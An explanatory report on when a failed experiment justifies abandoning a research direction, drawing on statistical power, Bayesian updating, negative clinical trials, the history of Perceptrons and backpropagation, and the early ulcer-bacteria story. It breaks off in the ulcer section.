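# Dropping research directions on thin negative evidence, in science and in automated research

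## What a failed experiment does and does not show

Dropping a research direction on thin negative evidence means giving up a family of related ideas because of a few tests that would probably have failed even if the ideas were good. The tests may have been too small to detect the effect, or faulty, or they may have tried a poor version of an idea that had better ones. The usual example in artificial intelligence is the decline of work on neural networks after 1969, which followed proofs about the limits of the simplest ones. Giving up is often right, though, because many ideas don't work and pursuing them takes time from other research. It is hard to work out how much a particular failure should count.

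A null result is the outcome of a test that did not show the effect the researcher was looking for. Machine learning produces many null results because its experiments are often cheap and increasingly automatic. The basic experiment is a training run, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the many numbers inside a model to make it do better on a body of data. The researcher then scores the model. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds will get slightly different scores.

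A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, but its researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. Anthropic used a different measure and put the share of its AI research and development work led by its model Claude at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

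### The idea and everything around it

No experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, the logician Willard Van Orman Quine extended it to knowledge in general, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with background assumptions, or auxiliaries, such as that the instrument works, the sample is clean, and nothing else interfered. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliaries must be false, but the failure alone does not show which.

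Suppose a researcher predicts that a new rule for updating a model's weights during training will beat the standard rule. The prediction assumes that the code implements the new rule correctly, that settings such as the size of each update suit the new rule and not only the old one, that the run is long enough for the advantage to appear, and that the score is sensitive enough to detect it. If the experiment shows no advantage, the idea is wrong or at least one of these assumptions is.

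In practice, researchers can test many auxiliary assumptions separately. This limits their ability to defend an idea indefinitely by blaming one more assumption, as a strong reading of the thesis would allow. They can plant an effect of known size and check whether the setup detects it, or use the same code to reproduce a result that others have established. If the setup passes, much of the blame shifts to the idea.

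What a failed experiment shows depends on the test's soundness and its power, which people often confuse. A test is sound if the experimenters built and ran it so that it could have shown the effect. A bug in the code or a contaminated sample makes a test unsound. Power is the chance that a sound test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. A test with high power for a large effect may have almost none for a small one.

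Comparing two training methods on one seed each is a very weak test, even when done correctly, if the improvement is no larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose a change to the training method raises the score by half a point, and the standard deviation between seeds is also half a point. A researcher who compares one run with the change against one run without it, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, will detect the gain about 11% of the time. With four seeds on each side the chance rises to 29%, and reaching 80% takes about 16 on each side.

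### How far a null result should move belief

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write *p* for the power of the test and *v* for the probability that the test is sound, and assume that an unsound test always gives a null. If the idea is good, the test shows the effect with probability *vp*, so the chance of a null is 1 − *vp*. If the idea is bad, a test with the customary false-positive rate of 0.05 gives a null 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a null result compares the two:

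(1 − *vp*) / 0.95

To update, convert the prior belief into odds, multiply by this ratio, and convert back. (Strictly, a broken test gives no false positives either, so the denominator should be 1 − 0.05*v*. Using 0.95 changes the results in the table below by a point at most.)

A 20% belief that an idea works is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If a good test, with power 0.8 and a 90% chance of being sound, comes back null, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.72)/0.95, or about 0.29. The odds fall to about 0.074, and belief drops to about 7%. If the test is poor, with power 0.2 and a 70% chance of being sound, the ratio is (1 − 0.14)/0.95, or about 0.91, and belief drops only to about 18%, though the two failures might look identical in a notebook.

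| Power *p* | Chance the test is sound *v* | Likelihood ratio of a null | Belief after, from 20% | Belief after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 7% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 7% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 14% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 18% | 48% |

In the row with perfect power, a working test would always detect a real effect. A negative result still leaves a 7% chance that the idea is right, because there is a 30% chance that something in the setup was broken. Adding patients or seeds can't lower that 7%, because it doesn't make the setup any less likely to be broken.

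Repetition runs into the same limit. Twelve null results from the poor test, each from an independently built setup, lower a 20% belief to about 6%, slightly below where the single good test leaves it. If all twelve came from the same code, so that either all of them were sound or none was, belief falls only to about 11%. (Both figures account for false positives exactly.) How much evidence twelve failures provide therefore depends mostly on what they had in common.

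The same arithmetic shows how the Duhem–Quine point applies in practice. Suppose two researchers see the good test fail, having both put the chance of a fault in it at 10%. Beforehand, the sceptic gave the idea a 20% chance of being right and the believer gave it 90%. After the null result, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a fault rises to 12% and the believer's to 29%, and the believer still gives the idea a 73% chance. Neither has made a mistake. They will keep disagreeing about what the failure meant until someone checks the setup, which is probably a better use of their time than arguing about the idea.

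### Small trials in medicine

In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978) re-examined 71 "negative" randomized controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. They checked whether each trial had enrolled enough patients to have more than a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement. This chance is called the trial's power. For a 25% improvement, 67 of the 71 trials were too small. For a 50% improvement, which would be a very good treatment, 50 were too small.

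A 90% chance is a demanding standard, and a trial with power of 0.85 would fail it but still be quite informative. The second half of the survey is harder to dismiss because it used the trials' actual results. Freiman and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval for each trial, roughly the range of true effects compatible with its data. That range included a 25% improvement in 57 of the trials and a 50% improvement in 34. This doesn't mean that the treatments worked, but Freiman and colleagues concluded that many of them "have not received a fair test."

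Researchers had cited the survey more than 700 times by 1994, according to Moher et al. (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*. But the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, noted that a similar sample of trials from 1988 was no better. They wanted doctors to stop calling such trials "negative", because the word implies that a trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

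Their main example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, a procedure that seals bleeding veins by injection. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real. If the trial was perfectly sound, putting *p* = 0.05 into the update rule gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the null result should not have changed anyone's belief about whether that difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

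Altman and Bland also describe 24 randomized trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. When analysts pooled the trials, they found a 22% reduction in deaths, well beyond what chance could explain. Only five of the trials had found a statistically significant effect on their own, because most were too small to detect it. Counting each non-significant trial as evidence against the drugs would have given a tally of 19 to 5 against them, even though a useless drug would produce only about one significant result in 24 by chance. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase's value.

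Their remedy is to look at the effect size and its confidence interval before the verdict. According to the James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, the statistician Frank Anscombe had already argued in 1963 that trials exist to estimate the range of plausible differences between treatments, not to deliver accept-or-reject decisions. A confidence interval distinguishes two kinds of null result that a significance test treats as the same. A narrow interval around zero rules out any effect worth having, while one that runs from serious harm to large benefit rules out very little.

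### How far a failure reaches

Even a sound and powerful test covers only what the experimenters tried. The scope of a null result is the range of methods, settings and scales to which the failure applies. A drug that fails at one dose in patients with advanced disease might still work at another dose or in patients with earlier disease. Similarly, a training method that fails on a small model might still work on a larger one. The failure may apply beyond the conditions tested, but that claim needs a supporting argument.

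Scope matters most when a researcher is deciding whether to give up a whole direction. Suppose a direction has a 20% chance of being good, and that if it is, three in ten of its variants work. Any particular variant then has a 6% chance of working. A researcher runs the good test (power 0.8, 90% likely to be sound) on one variant and gets a null. The chance that the variant works falls from 6% to under 2%, and the researcher can reasonably stop working on it. The chance that the direction is good falls only from 20% to about 16%, because a null was still quite likely in a good direction, where seven in ten variants don't work.

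People will disagree about what share of a direction's variants would work if the direction were good, and usually nobody knows. A physicist who thinks a theory depends entirely on its central claim will put the share near one, so a single clean failure nearly settles the matter. Machine learning researchers have reason to put it low, because their methods often depend on settings found by trial and error. A failure's scope can also shrink later, when cheaper computing or better data make the failure less relevant to current conditions.

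### Working on an idea without believing it

The arithmetic so far has been about belief, but a researcher also has to decide whether to keep working on an idea. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means stating it more precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, follow Laudan in holding the two to separate standards, and stress that a person can pursue an idea without believing it or even thinking it probable.

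Without some such distinction, researchers would work only on what the evidence already favoured, and new ideas would never collect any evidence. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the established one, because fewer people have worked on it. Laudan and Rachel Laudan called this the problem of innovation. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, illustrates it with Copernicus, who did not have a finished rival to Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy when he took up the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. On the reading Fischer adopts, Copernicus was deciding where to put his effort, and he judged that further repairs to the old system were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper reorganization might do better.

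*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) rejects the view that pursuing an idea takes the same kind of support as accepting it, only less (say, 30% belief for a few more months of work and 95% for acceptance), because such a rule would always send people back to the best-established theories. Duerr and Fischer agree that some of the criteria differ in kind. Loose analogies and rules of thumb can justify trying an idea but not accepting it. An idea that people are to spend years on also has to offer some prospect of an interesting result, which truth alone doesn't guarantee.

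Laudan's rule was to pursue the line of research whose theories have been getting better at solving problems fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticized the rule in the context of the dispute over cognitive science. For this report, the problem is that the rule needs a track record, and a direction that researchers abandoned after three failed tests has hardly any.

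Duerr and Fischer take their alternative from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought of research as an economy in which researchers weigh what a line of work might yield, and how likely it is to yield it, against the resources it requires. This can justify another test of an improbable idea, such as the one that had a 7% chance of being right after the good test failed. Suppose a further test takes one day and, allowing for both power and soundness, has a 50% chance of showing the effect if the idea is right. If success would be worth 100 days of work, the expected gain is 0.07 × 0.5 × 100, or 3.5 days. False alarms add about a quarter of a day to the expected time, because a wrong idea has a 5% chance of producing one and each takes five days to run down. The expected gain is therefore nearly three times the expected time spent.

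If that test also gives a null, and its faults are independent of the first one's, belief in the idea drops to just under 4% and the expected gain from another test drops to 1.9 days, which is still more than the day it takes. After another null, the figures are about 2% and one day, and it's time to stop. If each test took a month, stopping would have been right from the beginning. Nobody had to believe the idea to justify these tests, and the researcher who stops has not shown that it is false, only that another day of testing has an expected gain of less than a day.

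The 100 days is the least certain figure in this calculation. If the guess were halved, only the first of the extra tests would be worth running. Duerr and Fischer doubt that such weighing can usually be reduced to a calculation, and leave it to the judgement of people who know the field. They also distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth more than the alternatives. The calculation above applies only to the first question, so a researcher with ten better ideas should not pursue this one even at a threefold return.

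Occasionally an experiment is worth running whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they could argue that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether it found the particle or excluded it. A null result would have been valuable because the collider had the power to make it informative. Most laboratory experiments lack that power, so the person deciding whether to continue has to judge how much a null result shows, which may be very little.

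In September 2026, people at OpenAI still judged which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company also wrote that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

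## Perceptrons and the decline of neural networks after 1969

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what the simplest neural networks can and can't compute. Around the same time, most American research on neural networks stopped, and it did not recover until the 1980s. The book is usually blamed for the decline. Its theorems are correct, so if researchers gave up too early, either they read more into the theorems than Minsky and Papert had proved, or the theorems had little effect on their decision.

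A neural network consists of simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Each of its output units multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by adjustable weights w₁, w₂, … and adds the products. The unit fires (outputs 1) if the sum reaches a threshold θ, and otherwise outputs 0. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each drew on up to 40 sensors through fixed wiring, and 8 output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units.

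The machine learned from its mistakes. If an output unit gave the right answer for a picture, nothing changed. If it stayed silent when it should have fired, the rule raised the weights on every input that was on, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, the rule lowered them. Write *x* for the list of inputs and *w* for the list of weights, count the threshold as one more weight, and let *y* be +1 for pictures on which the unit should fire and −1 for the rest. The correction after a mistake is then

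*w* ← *w* + α*yx*

where α sets the size of the step.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that this rule finds weights that work whenever such weights exist. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, gives a modern version. If some weight vector of length 1 gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and no example is longer than *R*, the rule makes at most (*R*/γ)² corrections, regardless of the number or order of the examples. To prove this, suppose the weights start at zero and α = 1. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the solution, so after *n* corrections the weight vector is at least *n*γ long. But the rule corrects only when the current weights get an example wrong, so each correction increases the squared length by at most *R*², and the length is at most *R*√*n*. Therefore *n*γ ≤ *R*√*n*, which means *n* is at most (*R*/γ)².

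The guarantee is conditional. If no weights work, the corrections never end.

### Exclusive or

The smallest task a single unit cannot compute is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the weighted sum is 0 and the unit must not fire, so the threshold θ must be above 0. With one input on, the unit must fire, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. On a graph, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

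Two layers of threshold units can compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. In the first layer, h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

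Units such as h₁ and h₂, which lie between the inputs and the output, are now called hidden units. Researchers understood all this well before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes a 1961 review of the field in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or as his example and noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function. Hawkins also pointed out that nobody knew how to train the intermediate units. Rosenblatt's rule needs the right answer for each unit it corrects, but the training examples give the right answer for the output and not for h₁ or h₂.

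The Mark I could get around this limit for XOR because its association units were hidden units with fixed wiring. If two of them happened to have the wiring of h₁ and h₂, the rule would learn the remaining weights. XOR alone was therefore not a serious problem for Rosenblatt's machine, and Minsky and Papert had to ask a harder question.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert asked how much of a picture an association unit has to take in for a perceptron to compute a given predicate. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a picture, such as whether it contains an odd number of dark points. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of inputs that any one of its association units draws on, and the order of a predicate as the smallest order of any perceptron that can compute it. They put no limit on the number of association units. They were interested in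 perceptrons because they combined many small, local pieces of evidence in parallel, so in their view perceptrons couldn't usefully compute a predicate whose order kept growing with the size of the picture.

Parity, the question of whether the number of active inputs is odd, has the highest possible order, equal to the total number of inputs *N*. Because parity depends only on the number *t* of active inputs, averaging over all rearrangements of the inputs turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial in *t* whose degree is at most the order. As *t* goes from 0 to *N*, the correct answer flips *N* times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *N* times and therefore have degree at least *N*. The Mark I's limit of 40 connections allowed at most 40 crossings, but parity over its 400 sensors needs 400.

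Removing the limit on connections doesn't make parity practical for this kind of machine. In the standard form that Minsky and Papert used, where each association unit fires only if all its inputs are on, the weights for parity grow exponentially with the number of inputs, *N*. Liu derives from their result that learning parity from scratch takes at least 2^*N*/*N* corrections, which is more than 52,000 for 20 inputs and about 27 billion for 40.

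Their other main example was connectedness, the question whether the dark points form a single figure. Its order also grows without limit, at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. A simple proof shows that a perceptron cannot compute connectedness if each of its association units covers only a small patch of the picture. Minsky and Papert drew four versions of a long figure, which differ only at the two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone makes it one piece, but changing both leaves it in two. No association unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's sum simply add. If each change alone lifts the sum over the threshold, both together must lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure. This is the XOR problem again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs. A simple serial program can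 settle the question while remembering just two positions on the grid.

H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970 and objected that people are also bad at tasks such as judging parity and connectedness. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's own cover showed two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception, so in Block's view a machine that failed at parity was failing where it should. That is a fair answer if the aim is to model the brain, but a less good one if the aim is to build a useful machine. Rosenblatt himself had in 1962 listed separating figure from background among the most baffling obstacles to perceptron research.

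### What they guessed about deeper networks

The theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and association units that each connect to a limited part of the input. They extend a little further, because, as Minsky and Papert pointed out, a network with a fixed number of layers and a limit on connections at each layer can still compute only predicates of limited order. But that limit rises quickly with each added layer. With two successive layers of units with 40 connections each, a unit in the second layer could depend on as many as 1,600 inputs, four times as many as the Mark I had.

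Parity is easy to compute if hidden units may connect to every input. For *N* inputs, a network can use *N* hidden units with thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *N*, connected to the output with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The output then fires exactly when the number of active inputs is odd. For 400 inputs this takes 160,000 connections into the hidden layer, against about 20,000 at most in the Mark I. That is a lot of hardware but far from impossible, and none of the weights is larger than 1. One of the theorems in *Perceptrons* also illustrates the value of another layer. If a picture is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, then "more points in A than in C" and "more points in B than in C" each have order 1, but the order of the two combined with "and" grows without limit as the picture grows. One extra unit that takes the two answers as its inputs solves the problem.

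Minsky and Papert proved nothing about learning in multilayer networks. Near the end of the book, they listed the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and wrote that they saw no reason to expect these to carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile," and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. Two years later, in a report on MIT's Project MAC, they wrote that almost nothing was known about what networks with hidden units could compute, and that they believed such networks could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

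Minsky and Papert's statements about multilayer networks are quite careful as opinions. In *Perceptrons*, they imagined a reader suggesting that they just build a perceptron and see whether it could recognize connected figures, and they answered "No." That answer has some merit, because a trial on small pictures doesn't settle what happens on large ones. But multilayer networks are so general that, as Liu explains, it was hard to prove anything specific about them. By accepting only proof as evidence, Minsky and Papert were left with only an opinion about the machines that mattered most, and no evidence either way.

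Readers nevertheless took the book as a judgment of neural networks as a whole. Papert complained in 1988 that the AI community had treated the work as proof that neural nets were universally bad. He had a point about what the book said, but neither he nor Minsky had done much to discourage the broader reading. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those." Papert wrote that part of their motive was to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications of the method.

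### Who had stopped before the book came out

Popular histories generally follow Minsky's version. The Open University notes that people often credit the book with ending the perceptron's generous funding, and *The Perceptron*, from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the rivalry between Minsky and Rosenblatt as a key reason for the delay of nearly half a century. The two were indeed rivals who had attended the same New York high school, and audiences at conferences around 1960 treated their arguments as entertainment. Triple Ampersand (2020) calls this version the "official-history mode", a term it takes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Olazaran, and distinguishes it from how researchers in the area saw the dispute.

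The dates don't fit the popular version well, because the two main American groups building such machines besides Rosenblatt's had both given up by about 1966. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had a good learning rule for a single layer and tried to extend it to more. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." The most they could do was train the first of two layers with the second held fixed. The single-layer rule was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, so they moved to that. Other engineers later used the same rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

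A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute met the same obstacle with its machine, Minos. Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that the money was running out and that it "was getting harder to do a little more each time." Around 1965 the group turned to the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it the programming language LISP and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey. Nils Nilsson, another member, still expected neural networks to be useful someday but thought the group had gone about as far as it could.

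This reduces the book's share of the blame more than Minsky's. He had argued against perceptrons in person since the late 1950s and in print since 1961, and he had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute. The early researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that his arguments had an effect before the book was published. Olazaran attributes the critics' victory mostly to power. He holds that evidence alone never closes a scientific controversy, and that the critics won because they had the advantage of the digital computer, the growing success of symbolic AI and support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. The interviews also support a simpler explanation, the failure to train more than one layer. Widrow said that this, if anything, was why he had stopped, and Rosen called the same problem "most critical" for his group.

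Money also mattered, though accounts conflict. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that his office gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" *Perceptrons* appeared. A colleague at Rosenblatt's memorial in 1971 said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to show direct military relevance. Either way, *Perceptrons* can explain little of his loss of funding, and none of the later cuts to robotics and other parts of AI that Minsky and Papert favoured.

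When Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, he was still working on a perceptron, called Tobermory, that was meant to see, hear and speak. Without *Perceptrons*, the two Stanford groups would still have left the field and Rosenblatt would still have been short of money. The book probably did more harm later, by discouraging researchers who might have returned.

### Training the hidden layers

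Three capable groups tried and failed to train hidden layers early on, but their failures had a common cause. All three used units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, an auxiliary assumption that had nothing to do with whether multilayer networks were a good idea. With such units, a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, so there is no clue about which way to move the weight. The three failures were therefore much weaker evidence than three independent ones would have been. Widrow himself wrote in 1990 that the solution had not occurred to researchers in the 1960s largely because they worked almost exclusively with these units.

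The solution is back-propagation. Replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a unit with total input *s* gives the output *o* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). The slope of this curve is *o*(1 − *o*), which is never zero. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Run an example forward through the network and record every unit's output.
2. For each output unit *k*, with target *t*, compute the error signal δ_k = *o*_k(1 − *o*_k)(*t*_k − *o*_k).
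3. For each hidden unit *j*, add up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiply by *j*'s own slope: δ_j = *o*_j(1 − *o*_j) Σ δ_k*w*_kj.
4. Change each weight by a small constant times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from.

The third step provides the missing measure of how much the hidden unit contributed to the error. Together the steps move every weight in the direction that reduces the total error fastest, using about as much computation as one extra pass through the network. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, the procedure is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. It can settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

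Rosenblatt came close to backpropagation in 1962. He described sending errors back from the outputs towards the sensors and used the word "back-propagating", but he had no gradient to work with and no theory of how such a network would perform. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the 1960s for other purposes. Around 1970 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out the method for neural networks and took the idea to Minsky.

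Werbos told Olazaran that he had presented his method for training multilayer perceptrons as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky had found it unpromising. He recalled a Harvard scientist then telling him that his 20-page paper on the method was clear and would work, but wasn't important enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead used the method for forecasting in political science. Minsky also remembered the idea, and said he had dismissed it because it needed something like 100,000 repetitions, computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, and such methods usually got stuck in a local minimum. Both men had a stake in the matter and were recalling events from nearly 20 years earlier, but they agreed that Werbos had proposed a method for training hidden layers within a year or two of the book and that nobody with influence thought it worth trying.

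The revival of neural networks came from outside mainstream AI. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described networks with symmetric connections that always settle into a low-energy state, and each such state can store a memory. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, a related network with hidden units that could learn. By then David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each arrived at versions of back-propagation. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the papers that made the method famous. They responded directly to Minsky and Papert, writing that "their pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced." Their demonstrations included XOR and a small network that learned parity for four inputs.

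### The 1988 reply

Minsky and Papert answered in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They argued that back-propagation was only an efficient way to do hill-climbing, or improving a system by small steps, and that everyone in the early days of cybernetics had known that hill-climbing works on easy problems and deteriorates on large ones. The parity network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn a task with only 16 possible inputs. They asked, "Is this a good result or a bad result?" and said that nobody could tell without knowing why the network needed so many. Papert wrote that the new theories might rest on quicksand, because they depended on toy problems and no analysis showed that the performance would hold up at realistic sizes.

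This was right on the evidence available in 1988. Rumelhart and his colleagues had shown that hidden layers could learn, but they had said that their evidence on local minima came from simulations, and nobody had shown that the method would scale. But Minsky and Papert also predicted that no single uniform kind of machine would ever scale up, and they had no more evidence for this than they had had for calling the extension to multilayer networks "sterile".

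For a while events seemed to favour Minsky and Papert. In the 1990s interest in neural networks fell again, partly because networks with more than a few layers trained badly. The formula for the hidden units suggests why. The slope *o*(1 − *o*) is never more than 0.25, so unless the weights are large, five layers shrink the error signal to less than a thousandth of its size. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which look for the dividing line with the widest margin (the γ of the perceptron proof) and whose training always finds the single best solution. Bottou, who had worked on neural networks through this period, discussed the 1969 book's remarks on such "extinction cycles" in the 2015 talk *Perceptrons Revisited* and asked what they implied for the newest wave of neural network research.

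That wave had begun in earnest in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight layers of weights in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards and a different curve in place of the S-shaped one. It was trained by back-propagation, a form of hill-climbing, which scaled to a task of this size and has continued to scale since.

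### Could it have worked earlier?

If neural networks needed the computers of 2012, stopping work on them in the 1960s may have done little harm. Minsky and Papert disagreed about part of this. Papert wrote in 1988 that the new demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and told Olazaran that they would have needed little funding even in the 1960s. He meant this as a criticism of the demonstrations, but it also weakens the excuse that computers weren't yet powerful enough.

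Rough arithmetic supports him for small networks. The four-input parity network had 25 adjustable numbers. At 200 arithmetic operations per presentation, the 45,200 presentations would have taken about 9 million operations, or a minute and a half on a large scientific computer of 1960 that did 100,000 a second. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1986 to pronounce English text, had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, which gave it about 18,000 weights. At six operations per weight, a million training letters would have taken about 30 hours on a machine of 1970 that did a million operations a second. A laboratory with ARPA money could easily have obtained that much computer time, but it was too much for a student to ask for.

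Training the 2012 network required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the 1970 machine about 16,000 years and the fastest supercomputers of 1988 about 16 years. The labelled photographs didn't exist then either. An earlier return to neural networks would therefore have produced modest programs for reading characters or pronouncing words, perhaps a decade or more sooner, and it isn't clear that they would have beaten the hand-written rules of the day. With years of extra practice, researchers would probably also have found the problem of the shrinking error signal sooner and had a cure ready when the hardware arrived. It's hard to say how much that would have helped, but it could have brought the 2012 result forward by a few years at most, because the result depended on the hardware.

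On this view Widrow was right to leave. The rule he had devised with his student Marcian Hoff went into millions of modems. Hoff went to Intel and became known for the first microprocessor, which did more for neural networks in the long run than a few more years of work on hidden layers would have done. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that building him a larger machine would have been pointless. He was probably right too, since a bigger perceptron of the old design would still have had only one trainable layer.

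The researchers who continued working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, worked mostly alone and far from the main centres of AI. Even while doubting multilayer networks, the field could have kept the option open by supporting a few more such researchers at little cost. It could also have tested Werbos's method on a small problem, which would have taken one programmer and an afternoon of computer time.

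## Stomach bacteria, ulcers and models of when a field stops looking

Ulcer researchers also went without a simple check, a second stain on some slides of stomach tissue. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined tissue from more than a thousand people and found no bacteria living in the stomach. For the next 30 years doctors treated peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum just beyond it, mainly by reducing stomach acid. In the 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, showed that a common stomach bacterium, now named *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause.

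Philosophers of science often cite Palmer's study as an example of a faulty negative result that stopped work on a good idea. Mathematical models also show how a researcher, or a whole field, can drop the better of two options without anyone making a mistake. The models are sound, but the ulcer story fits them less well than it seems to, because most researchers had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published.

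### Palmer's biopsies

Researchers had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the 19th century. In 1938 J. L. Doenges found them in 43% of 242 stomachs at autopsy, but most of the tissue had decayed too far for him to say anything about disease. Two years later Stone Freedberg and L. E. Barron found them, after a long search, in 37% of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed. Freedberg and Barron saw no sign that the bacteria did harm.

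All this tissue came from corpses or from people ill enough to need an operation, so the bacteria might have colonised it late. Palmer avoided that problem by taking small samples by suction from living people, about a fifth of them healthy. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) gives his total as 1,180 subjects, while Marshall's letter, one of the two published as Warren and Marshall (1983), *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis*, gives 1,140 specimens. Palmer saw nothing that he could reasonably call a spirochaete, the kind of spiral bacterium that earlier observers had described. He thought they had seen bacteria from the mouth that multiplied after death or close to ulcers.

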